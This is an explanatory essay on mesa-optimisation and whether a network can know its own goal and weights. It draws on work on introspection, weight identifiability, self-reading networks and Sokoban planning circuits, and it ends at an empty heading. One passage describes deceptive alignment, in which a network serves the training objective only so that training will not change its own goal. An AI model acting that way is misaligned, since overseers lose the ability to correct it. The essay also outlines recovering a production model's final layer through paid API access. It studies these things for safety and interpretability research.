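# Mesa-optimisation and whether a network can know the weights that give it a goal

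## What is a learned goal, and what would knowing it involve?

Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a neural network that is itself an optimiser. Given an input, the network searches among possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective of its own. This mesa-objective is encoded in the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, and may differ from the objective used to train the network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking "mesa" from the Greek for "below" as a counterpart to "meta". They were concerned about safety, since a capable system could competently pursue something that nobody had asked for. Mesa-optimisation also raises the narrower question of whether such a network could say what its goal is and how its weights produce that goal.

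### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Its weights are the numbers in the function that stay the same from one input to the next. A large language model, which continues text, has billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the function. The input enters as numbers, each layer multiplies and adds them using its weights, and the last layer produces an output. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for each input.

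*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the flow of information through a transformer, the design behind current language models, as a running total. The network turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to that vector. An attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms what has accumulated at that position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they often read or alter activations there. The network uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins. A language model's own earlier words therefore become part of its input, so when it seems to know something about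 itself, the information may have come from that text.

Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. The training program runs the network on examples and scores the outputs with a loss function, where lower is better. It computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward based on the results of the network's actions, and training adjusts the weights to increase it. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

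Developers design a network's training process but do not write the algorithm the network learns, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such a sum with simple carries, but the network had learned a method built on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

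### The goal inside and the goal ascribed

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights. They call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion on which it scores networks the base objective. A network that it finds need not be an optimiser. Training selects an image classifier for making few errors, for example, but the classifier can label an image without searching for anything. Another network could run a planning algorithm that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks one by its outcome. That network would be a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it picks by would be its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the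 whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, and does not refer to a smaller agent inside it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which somebody shaped to keep water in the bottle but which runs no search itself. The cap still has a behavioural objective, meaning the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Formally, this is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover (inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to a reward that would explain them). Everything has a behavioural objective, including bricks. The bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap, which is true but uninformative. The mesa-objective, by contrast, is the criterion that a network's internal search actively uses.

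In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger contrasted his definition, which depends on what happens inside the network, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a thing has goals if treating it as having them predicts what it does. Hubinger argued that two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by searching on an objective and the other by applying a bundle of heuristics, and then behave differently in a new situation. A definition based only on behaviour would have to count them as the same until then.

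Mesa-optimisers in this strict sense are hard to identify. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, and that it would be hard to judge whether a particular network qualifies when so little is visible inside it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since argued that at least one small network does, a player of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that plans its moves. Studies of language models usually look at a looser kind of goal, a tendency to choose or favour something, without proof that a search lies behind it. A model that correctly states such a tendency knows its goal in the modest sense of knowing what it is disposed to pursue, whether or not a mesa-objective in the strict sense lies underneath.

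### What training selects

Hubinger and colleagues compress the relation between the two objectives into two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where}$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is a complete setting of the weights, and θ* is the setting at the end of training. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and π_θ is the policy that a network with weights θ follows. O_base is the base objective and O_mesa is the mesa-objective. The notation "π | θ" means that the weights determine the objective by which the network judges a policy. 𝔼 means an average over the situations that may arise, and "arg max" means "the choice that makes what follows as large as possible".

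The lower line of the formula describes a network that finds the policy that best serves the objective in its weights. The upper line describes training, which scores that policy on the base objective and keeps the weights whose policy scores highest. O_mesa does not appear in the upper line, so the network's objective affects training only through the policy it produces.

Both lines are idealised. Gradient descent makes local improvements and is not guaranteed to reach the best setting, and the lower line depends on the stated assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the optimal policy for its objective. Without that assumption, the goal is even harder to identify. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. The robot cleans well only until it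 corrects that belief.

### The button and the lamp

Their simplest example involves no mistaken beliefs. In the training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on whether the lamp is on. One network has the mesa-objective of maximising button presses, and another has that of maximising lamp light. Both press the button as often as they can. In the formula, the two settings of θ yield the same π and therefore have the same O_base, so the upper line gives no reason to choose one over the other. Longer training in the same environment doesn't help, because the two networks score the same in every further episode.

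Hubinger says in the AXRP interview that inductive bias decides which goal a network learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. The difference between the goals shows in behaviour only when the surroundings change. If someone disconnects the lamp and the networks can detect this, the light-seeking network no longer has a reason to press the button, while the button-seeking network keeps pressing it. Hubinger makes the same point with mazes. Every training maze has a green arrow at its exit, so an onlooker can't tell whether a network that navigates well is heading for exits or for arrows until it is put in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle.

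Reward arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press, and this delay makes it possible to tell that the lamp earns the reward and the button does not. An observer with the record of rewards could therefore work out the base objective, but not which of the two networks training had produced, because both collected the same rewards at the same moments.

A network trying to learn its own goal would face the same difficulty. If either network studied its own conduct in training, it could no more tell which of the two goals it had than an outside observer could. If instead it knew how its training worked, it might reason that the lamp brought the reward, that training therefore shaped it to light the lamp, and that lighting the lamp must be its goal. The button-seeking network could argue this well and still be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues draw the distinction that explains the error: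 information about the base objective can enter a network's model of the world without entering its objective. They also list ways in which a mesa-optimiser might learn about the selection it is under, from small hints that improve its score, from text or data that describe its situation, or, in a more advanced system, from noticing that it seems well designed for some purpose. All of these lead to knowledge of the base objective, which is not enough by itself to identify the mesa-objective.

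### Goal, current state and mechanism

Let the light-seeking network answer questions in words, and there are three different things it might get right.

The network might know its goal, its current state or its mechanism. If it knows its goal, it can say that it presses the button to get light and would stop if someone cut the wire. If it knows its current state, which consists of its activations, it can report that it represents a press six seconds ago and a lamp due to light in four. If it knows its mechanism, it can say which weights turn an image of the room into an estimate of future light, how its search compares pressing with waiting, and how the estimate determines its choice. The weights fix the goal and the mechanism, so both last, while the current state changes from moment to moment.

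The network could know its goal and know nothing about its mechanism. If someone asked what it would do if the wire were cut, it could feed the imagined room through the same evaluation that guides its real actions, find that pressing leads to no light, and report that it would not press. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that a model may predict its own behaviour in this way, by simulating its own forward pass. The answer would be correct, and it would depend on the weights, since the button-seeking network would answer differently by the same process. But the process would run the weights without inspecting them, so the network might be unable to say which weights produced the answer, however much of its weights a network could report in principle.

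People are in much the same position. They sought out food and company long before anyone had heard of neurons, and they had to study the world to learn that evolution had produced them. Hubinger and colleagues make this comparison too. Acting on a goal does not require the ability to state it. In deceptive alignment, a network serves the base objective during training so that training will not change its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The network must have an objective that extends across changes to its weights, have a model of the base objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. Being able to state its own mesa-objective is not one of the conditions. In their toy example of deceptive alignment, they stipulate that the agent knows all the relevant facts, including its own objective.

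### Introspection and what passes for it

Only some ways of arriving at a correct statement about oneself count as introspection. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), many philosophical accounts treat introspection as a capacity to discern one's own mental states immediately and with privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person knows without consulting evidence, while everyone else has to go by the person's face, words or blood sugar. The paper then defines strict privileged access for language models. A model has it for a quantity if the model can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outside observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot.

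Comşa and Shanahan prefer a "lightweight" conception of introspection, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his answer, so he meets the lightweight conception's conditions. But he hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have said the same.

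Under their replacement definition, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The third party may use any method but has no special knowledge of the situation.

They tried the criterion on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each next token is chosen. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting, and when told to write a factual one, they answered "low". In a second test, the models judged sentences from themselves and from each other. They had no advantage in judging their own temperature and did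 no better than chance. This is good evidence that the models were judging by the style of the text, but weaker evidence about introspection in general, because the sampling step applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The setting may therefore leave no trace in the activations beyond the tokens it helped to choose.

The criterion gives sensible answers when applied to goals. If the light-seeking network reports that it wants light, and a bystander could learn the same thing by unplugging the lamp for one episode, the report adds little. But if a language model has a goal that affects its behaviour only in rare situations, an outsider might need thousands of trial runs to find it, and one truthful answer from the model would save most of that work. The comparison also depends on the outsider's tools, since Song and colleagues count a self-report as introspection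 when a third party could match it only by a more demanding examination of the model's internals.

Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard. They point out that every computation in a language model runs on its hidden activations, and that nobody thinks a model introspects just because it reads those activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They want evidence of second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. Accurate reports are not enough to show this, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's representations. This is a strong demand, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it belongs to one family of theories. Other philosophers hold that people know their own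 minds by the same inferences they use on others, or that they answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. For finding out what a network is disposed to pursue, the comparison with an outsider is more useful, because it bears directly on whether asking the network is worthwhile and can be settled by experiment.

Introspection, then, is a report about oneself that is caused by the internal fact it describes and does not rest on evidence that anyone could use. Confabulation is a plausible account of one's own workings that those workings did not cause. The term comes from research on people, who often make up explanations of their own behaviour, as Singh and colleagues note, citing 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Language models have another reason to confabulate because, as Lindsey (2026) observes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in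 Large Language Models*, their training text is full of people describing their inner lives. Models can learn from this text to sound introspective whether or not they are.

A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but Lindsey notes that it may say so because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture. He therefore asks that a self-description be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. He also asks that the state influence the description through processes inside the model. A model that infers its preoccupation by rereading its last few sentences doesn't meet this condition, because any reader could make the same inference.

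### Tools for looking from outside

Researchers have a small set of interpretability tools for checking a self-report against the network, and five are common in this field.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations and may miss what the network uses.

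A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen a concept or tendency. Lindsey made one for capital letters by recording a model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control text.

Ablation is the removal or silencing of a component to see what stops working.

Zhang and colleagues describe how networks pack more features into their activations than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this problem by re-expressing the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

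An adapter is a small set of extra weights, usually of a type called LoRA, that researchers train on top of a model whose original weights stay fixed. Everything the fine-tuning added is therefore in one place.

The lamp example shows why one tool is seldom enough. Probing might reveal that both networks represent the coming light, since a network can predict the light without pursuing it. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to intervene. If they ablated the components that carry the prediction, the light-seeking network should stop pressing the button, while the button-seeking network should continue.

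## Can information about the weights reach what a network reports?

A researcher who wants to know a network's weights can open the file that stores them. The network has no such file to consult while it runs. Its computation has the form

$$y = f(x;\,\theta)$$

where x is the input, y is the output and θ, as before, is the setting of the weights. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the set of next-token probabilities. The semicolon separates what the function receives from the numbers that make it the function it is. The weights do the computing but are not among the inputs. If someone asks a model for the value of its ten-thousandth weight, the question does not contain that number, and nothing in the standard design looks it up.

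Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Their comparison is about activations, but it fits weights at least as well, because a transformer uses every layer's weights without holding a description of any of them.

Still, y depends on θ. Different weights can produce different reports, so information about the weights can get through.

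### Four routes from the weights to a report

One route is through the present activations. When a vector x reaches a layer with weight matrix W, the layer passes on the product Wx. In a model of width 8,192, a square matrix holds about 67 million weights, but Wx is only 8,192 numbers, each a sum over one row of the matrix. Later layers therefore receive the effect of the weights on this input, not the weights themselves. That may be enough for a useful report. A network could report that it is about to press the button, for example, if later layers can read that from earlier ones. Experiments on activations test how far language models can do this. Only the step that picks the next token reads the last layer's output, so that layer's weights can influence later reports only through the tokens chosen.

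Training can also store a self-description in the weights, just as it stores the capital of France. The model then recites the description without examining anything, and the description may well be true. Experiments on fine-tuned models test whether such descriptions appear without anyone teaching them directly. But if someone later edits the weights that produce a behaviour and leaves the description alone, the model will go on giving the outdated answer.

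A third possibility is that a model infers what it is like from its past outputs. A model that finds forty button presses in its transcript can conclude that it likes pressing buttons, but anyone else who reads the transcript can conclude the same about the model. The models in Song and colleagues' experiment that guessed their temperature from the style of their own sentences were probably doing this.

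Finally, someone could give the model its own weight files and tools to analyse them. The weights would then be part of x. The model would be studying itself from the outside, and a different model could do the same analysis equally well with the same files.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

A network with two weights shows what behaviour can hide. Let

$$f(x) = a \cdot \max(0,\, bx)$$

The operation max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies its input by b, applies ReLU to get a hidden value, and multiplies that by a. One version has a = 2 and b = 3, and the other has a = 3 and b = 2.

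| Input | Hidden value, (a, b) = (2, 3) | Output | Hidden value, (a, b) = (3, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Both versions return 6x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. When b is positive, the outputs depend only on the product ab, so no number of questions can tell the two versions apart. An observer who can see the hidden value can work out both weights. If the hidden value is 3 when the input is 1, then b = 3, and the output of 6 gives a = 2.

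Suppose the network has a second output, meant to report b, that multiplies the hidden value by another weight, c. With c = 1 and an input of 1, the version with b = 3 correctly reports 3. But a network with b = 2, a = 3 and c = 1.5 also reports 3, which is wrong. Any two networks that compute the same function give the same answer to every question, including questions about their weights. If a question is about a weight that differs between them, at least one answer is wrong. Giving each network its own weight file as input avoids this problem because their inputs then differ.

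Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves a network's output unchanged. In a network that computes a₁·max(0, b₁x) + a₂·max(0, b₂x), swapping the pair (a₁, b₁) with (a₂, b₂) gives the same sum. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, a number with 158 digits, and all of them produce the same output. The activations have the same values in different positions.

This kind of ignorance does not prevent a network from knowing its goal, because networks that differ only in scaling or order act the same in every situation, including one where somebody has cut the lamp's wire. The button-seeking and light-seeking networks differ in more than scaling or order, since they compute different functions.

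### Recovering weights from behaviour

A ReLU network's behaviour often reveals all of its weights, apart from the scaling and order of its neurons. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet in creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron makes a straight crease, whose equation gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale. A deeper neuron's crease bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron, and the amount of bending gives the weight that connects them.

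They prove that this information determines the architecture and the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and rescaling, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. The proof assumes that the creases of each pair of connected neurons cross and that each flat piece corresponds to a single pattern of active neurons. In practice, using just the outputs, their algorithm reconstructed only the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

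*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the theory to every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide. Each has an open set of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. "Open" means that every setting close enough to one in the set is also in the set, not that the set contains most settings. The number of independent directions in which the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron allows one free rescaling. The two-weight network is too narrow for the theorem, but the same count holds there, since two weights minus one hidden neuron leaves one quantity, the product ab.

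Grillo and Montúfar also found an open set of weight settings with further redundancy. Removing any neuron from these networks would change the function, yet a continuous family of truly different weights produces the same function. Behaviour therefore does not always determine the weights, even in networks where every neuron is needed.

Much less is known about transformers. Some of their symmetries depend on how the network encodes the position of each token. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary encoding, which many current language models use, leaves far fewer equivalent weight settings than plain attention does. But *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes that identifiability has not been established in general for deep attention networks, even simplified ones. Nobody has proved that a full language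 model's behaviour determines its weights.

Outsiders have nevertheless been able to recover one layer of such a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through ordinary paid access, for under $20. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why this works. The last layer turns a short vector into a much longer list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so all the lists lie in a small subspace. An attacker can use standard linear algebra to find the dimension of that subspace and the layer's matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

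Behaviour constrains the activations too. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave the same way, then under standard technical assumptions an invertible affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. In the other direction, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) reports that, outside an exceptional set of weights, two networks compute the same function if their hidden responses match, up to the order of the units, on a suitable finite list of inputs.

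In principle, a network could learn much about its weights by studying its own behaviour. But the recovery methods need carefully chosen inputs and precise numerical outputs, which an ordinary conversation does not supply. Any outsider with the same access could also use these methods. Having the weights would not settle how the network works either. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) cites research on small networks trained on logical tasks, which found that more than one circuit could explain the same network. A network asked how it works might therefore have several defensible answers.

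### How much information could fit

Could a network hold a copy of its weights in its activations? Llama 3 70B, an openly released model from Meta, gives a sense of the sizes involved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The table below assumes 16 bits for each weight and each activation. It counts one residual-stream vector per layer, plus the keys and values, the numbers that attention stores for each token and uses when processing later tokens. The model has 8 key-value heads per layer, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of each head as 128 and the maximum context of the 3.1 version as 128K tokens.

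| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 70 billion × 16 | 1.12 trillion |
| Residual stream, one token | 80 × 8,192 × 16 | 10.5 million |
| Keys and values, one token | 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 | 2.6 million |
| Keys and values, full context | 2.6 million × 131,072 | 0.34 trillion |
| One output token | log₂ 128,000 | 17 |

The weights hold about 107,000 times as much data as one token's residual stream. The keys and values of a full context could hold less than a third of the weights, even if they held nothing about the text. Writing the weights out at 17 bits per token would take about 66 billion tokens, or half a million full contexts. These figures ignore compression, which is possible but would have to shrink the weights more than 100,000-fold to fit them into one token's residual stream.

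This rules out a full copy in a single step, but not a short, correct description. Whether a network seeks the button or the light takes one bit to state. An answer of 200 tokens can carry up to about 3,400 bits, which is plenty for a goal, some exceptions and a sketch of a mechanism. "This program sorts a list" can be true of a very long program without containing any of its code. The hard part is working out which short statement is true of 70 billion numbers.

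### Networks that can read their own weights

Some designs do put the weights among the inputs. The oldest is in Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993). Every connection in his network has a binary address. At each time step, a group of "analysing units" spells out an address, and a special input unit then receives the weight stored there:

$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\big(\lVert \text{ana}(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij}) \rVert^2\big)\, w_{ij}(t)$$

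Here w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, adr(w_ij) is its address, and ana(t) is the pattern on the analysing units. The function g is close to 1 when the pattern matches the address and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum in effect picks out one weight. A second group of units selects a weight to change in the same way. 37 binary units are enough to address any of 70 billion weights, but a network that reads one weight per step would need 70 billion steps to read them all.

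Schmidhuber offered this as a thought experiment. In a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993), he wrote that it showed only a theoretical possibility and left experiments for the future.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version that runs. At each step the matrix W multiplies the input and produces an output, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. It then multiplies the key and the query as well, which retrieves the values now stored under each, v̄ and v. The network changes its weights by the rule

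$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

The function φ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to one, σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1, and ⊗ combines two vectors into a matrix. The rule moves what is stored under the key towards what is stored under the query. If one entry of φ(q) is close to 1, v is almost exactly one column of W, so the network can read W one column at a time. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, and the network makes all later changes itself.

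The network classified new examples of five handwritten characters with 97.4% accuracy after seeing one example of each, compared with 97.2% for a similar design that rewrites a separate matrix. When the images switched partway through from characters to photographs, its accuracy on the photographs was 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the other design. Reading and rewriting its own weights therefore worked, and sometimes helped slightly. The experiments did not test whether the network could describe those weights.

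A neural network quine comes closer to a self-report. In programming, a quine is a program that prints its own source code. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. It cannot output them all at once, because a final layer with A inputs and B outputs already has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than one. Their network instead takes the position of a weight as input and returns that weight's value. Training minimises the sum of squared errors over all positions:

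$$L_{SR} = \sum_{c} \lVert f_\Theta(c) - \Theta_c \rVert^2$$

where Θ_c is the weight at position c and f_Θ(c) is the network's prediction of it. The target moves during training, since every update changes the weights that the network has to predict.

The network had 20,100 weights and an initial loss of 90.16, which gradient training reduced to 32.10. Chang and Lipson then alternated training with "regeneration", in which they overwrote the weights with the network's own predictions. The loss fell to 0.86, an average error of 0.0065 per weight. This is an odd way to gain self-knowledge, because it makes the description more accurate partly by changing the weights it describes. Regeneration without training quickly shrank every weight to zero, which yields a perfect but worthless quine. Chang and Lipson judged that the combined method avoided this because the weights kept a normal size.

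The quine also doesn't have to reproduce the fixed random matrix that feeds the position into the network. With 20,100 positions and 100 hidden units, that matrix has about two million entries. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that quines also depend on outside machinery for copying and training. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) describes another design, in which a network is applied to its own weights one at a time and counts as a self-replicator if it reproduces them closely enough.

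So a network can, in principle, take its own weights as data or learn to reproduce most of them. Standard language models lack the extra parts this requires, though, and a list of weights does not explain what they do. The quine, for example, can output 20,100 numbers but has no way to state what any of them is for.

### When would training reward self-knowledge?

Ordinary training rewards self-knowledge only when it improves an output that the loss scores. The same was true of Schmidhuber's network, because he judged its use of its own weights solely by its performance on ordinary tasks.

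Language models are trained mostly to predict text that people wrote. When a sentence begins "I chose the blue one because", the correct continuation depends on the writer's reasons, not on the model's own workings, so this training rewards knowledge of how people describe themselves.

How well fine-tuning on questions about the model works depends on what the trainers know. Suppose they ask both lamp networks what they want and reward the answer "light", since they meant to train both to seek light. Both networks learn to repeat what the trainers believe about them, even though it is false of the button-seeking network. To reward true answers, the trainers need to know independently whether the network has the property they ask about, for instance because they put it there themselves. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) take this approach in *Imprint Reader*, training a model to describe weight changes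 whose content they already know.

Some tasks reward self-knowledge even though they include no questions about the model itself. If wrong answers are penalised more than declining to answer, a model scores better when it can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. A planner may choose a better first move if it can predict its own later ones. Both tasks reward knowledge of abilities and dispositions, but knowing which weights produce them would add nothing to the score, so there is much less reason to expect ordinary training to produce knowledge of those weights.

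Even a network explicitly trained to reproduce its own weights can get worse at it when it is also trained on another task. Chang and Lipson trained a second quine to both classify handwritten digits and reproduce its weights, using the sum of the two errors as the loss. It reached 90.41% accuracy on the digits, against 96.33% for an identical network that didn't have to reproduce its weights, so self-replication used up capacity. The self-replication error began to rise after the first few rounds of training, and with further training it exploded while the network kept learning the digits. This was one small network with one balance between the two errors, and a different balance might have preserved self-replication.

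## What has been read from outside in networks that plan?

Ordinary training gives a network little reason to learn how its own weights work, but researchers can study those weights directly. One of the most detailed accounts of a network that plans is of a small one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost. To play well, a player has to work out later moves before making the first one.

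In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. These points are the base objective. The training was "model-free", meaning that nobody gave the network a simulator of the game or built a planning procedure into it.

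### The network

The network has about 1.3 million weights and uses the DRC(3,3) design. It receives the board as a 10 × 10 picture with one pixel for each square. It has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations, one for each square of the board. These activations carry over from one move to the next, which makes the network recurrent.

The weights that update the channels are grouped into small arrays called kernels. A 3 × 3 kernel computes a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel at every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. A final block then turns the channels into a move (up, down, left or right) and an estimate of the reward still to come.

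This layout makes the network unusually easy to interpret. A large weight on the left side of a kernel moves information to the right across the board, and a researcher can compare that movement with the rules of the game.

### Finding the plan with probes

The first evidence of a plan inside such networks came from probes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network of the same design. They used probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent (the figure that moves) would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The board alone doesn't determine either direction, because both depend on what the network will do. Simple probes that read the activations at a single square predicted both far better than probes that read the board.

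Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. Intervening in the third layer made the network solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when they redirected the agent and 80.6% when they redirected a box. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

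"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Of these three criteria, evaluation has the weakest evidence, mainly examples in which the decoded plan starts along a blocked route and then changes. In the Sokoban-playing agent the paper studies, paths grew from the boxes and from the targets at the same time, which suggested a search from both ends. When the agent was held still for the first five moves of a level, the decoded plans became more accurate.

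Taufeeque and colleagues probed their own network on harder levels. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the push changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success in any one of the other three directions. A probe's accuracy does not guarantee that such edits will change behaviour. The probe for the agent's own moves scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but editing the activations it read changed the agent's move in only 7.1% of cases.

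### How the weights build a plan

The probes showed that a plan was there but not how the weights produced it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and three of the same colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many can be interpreted without a probe. One channel, for example, marks the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They identified 59 "path channels", of which 20 are for the movement of boxes, 10 are for the movement of the agent and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. The channels can therefore represent, for the same square, a plan to push one box to the right soon and another box down later.

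A corridor that runs from left to right shows how a path forms. Let r_s be the value of the "box right" channel at square s. Leaving out the gates that regulate each update in the real network, the new value is roughly

$$r_s^{\text{new}} = r_s + f\,r_{s-1} + b\,r_{s+1} + e_s$$

The numbers f and b are weights in a kernel, and e_s is what the network adds based on the board. Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 7, so the agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network first places positive values next to the objects it detects, here on squares 1 and 6.

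The kernel then extends the path. The weight f copies each planned push one square to the right, so a path grows forwards from the box. The weight b copies each push one square to the left, so a second path grows backwards from the target. The first update adds squares 2 and 5 to the plan, and the second adds 3 and 4, which completes it. Other kernels copy values between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path runs straight until something stops it.

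Obstacles and endpoints stop a path because e_s is negative there. The same kernels spread these negative values. If a path from the box runs into a wall on its right, b carries the negative value back along the path square by square, until the path fades and another route can replace it. This is a form of backtracking. To test this, the researchers forced the negative values near one wall to be positive, and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated the intervention on examples from 512 levels. It stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but 48.9% in the short-term ones, where they think negative values also serve other purposes.

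When two routes remain open, the short-term channels compete. Negative weights connect the channels for different directions at the same square, so if "down" is slightly stronger than "right", it suppresses "right" and grows stronger. On a level with two equally good routes, the network soon settled on one. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active. This competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

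Other channels convert the box's path into a path for the agent, which must stand behind a box to push it. Still others pick out the next move at the agent's square and spread it across the whole grid, where the final block reads it.

### Tests of the account

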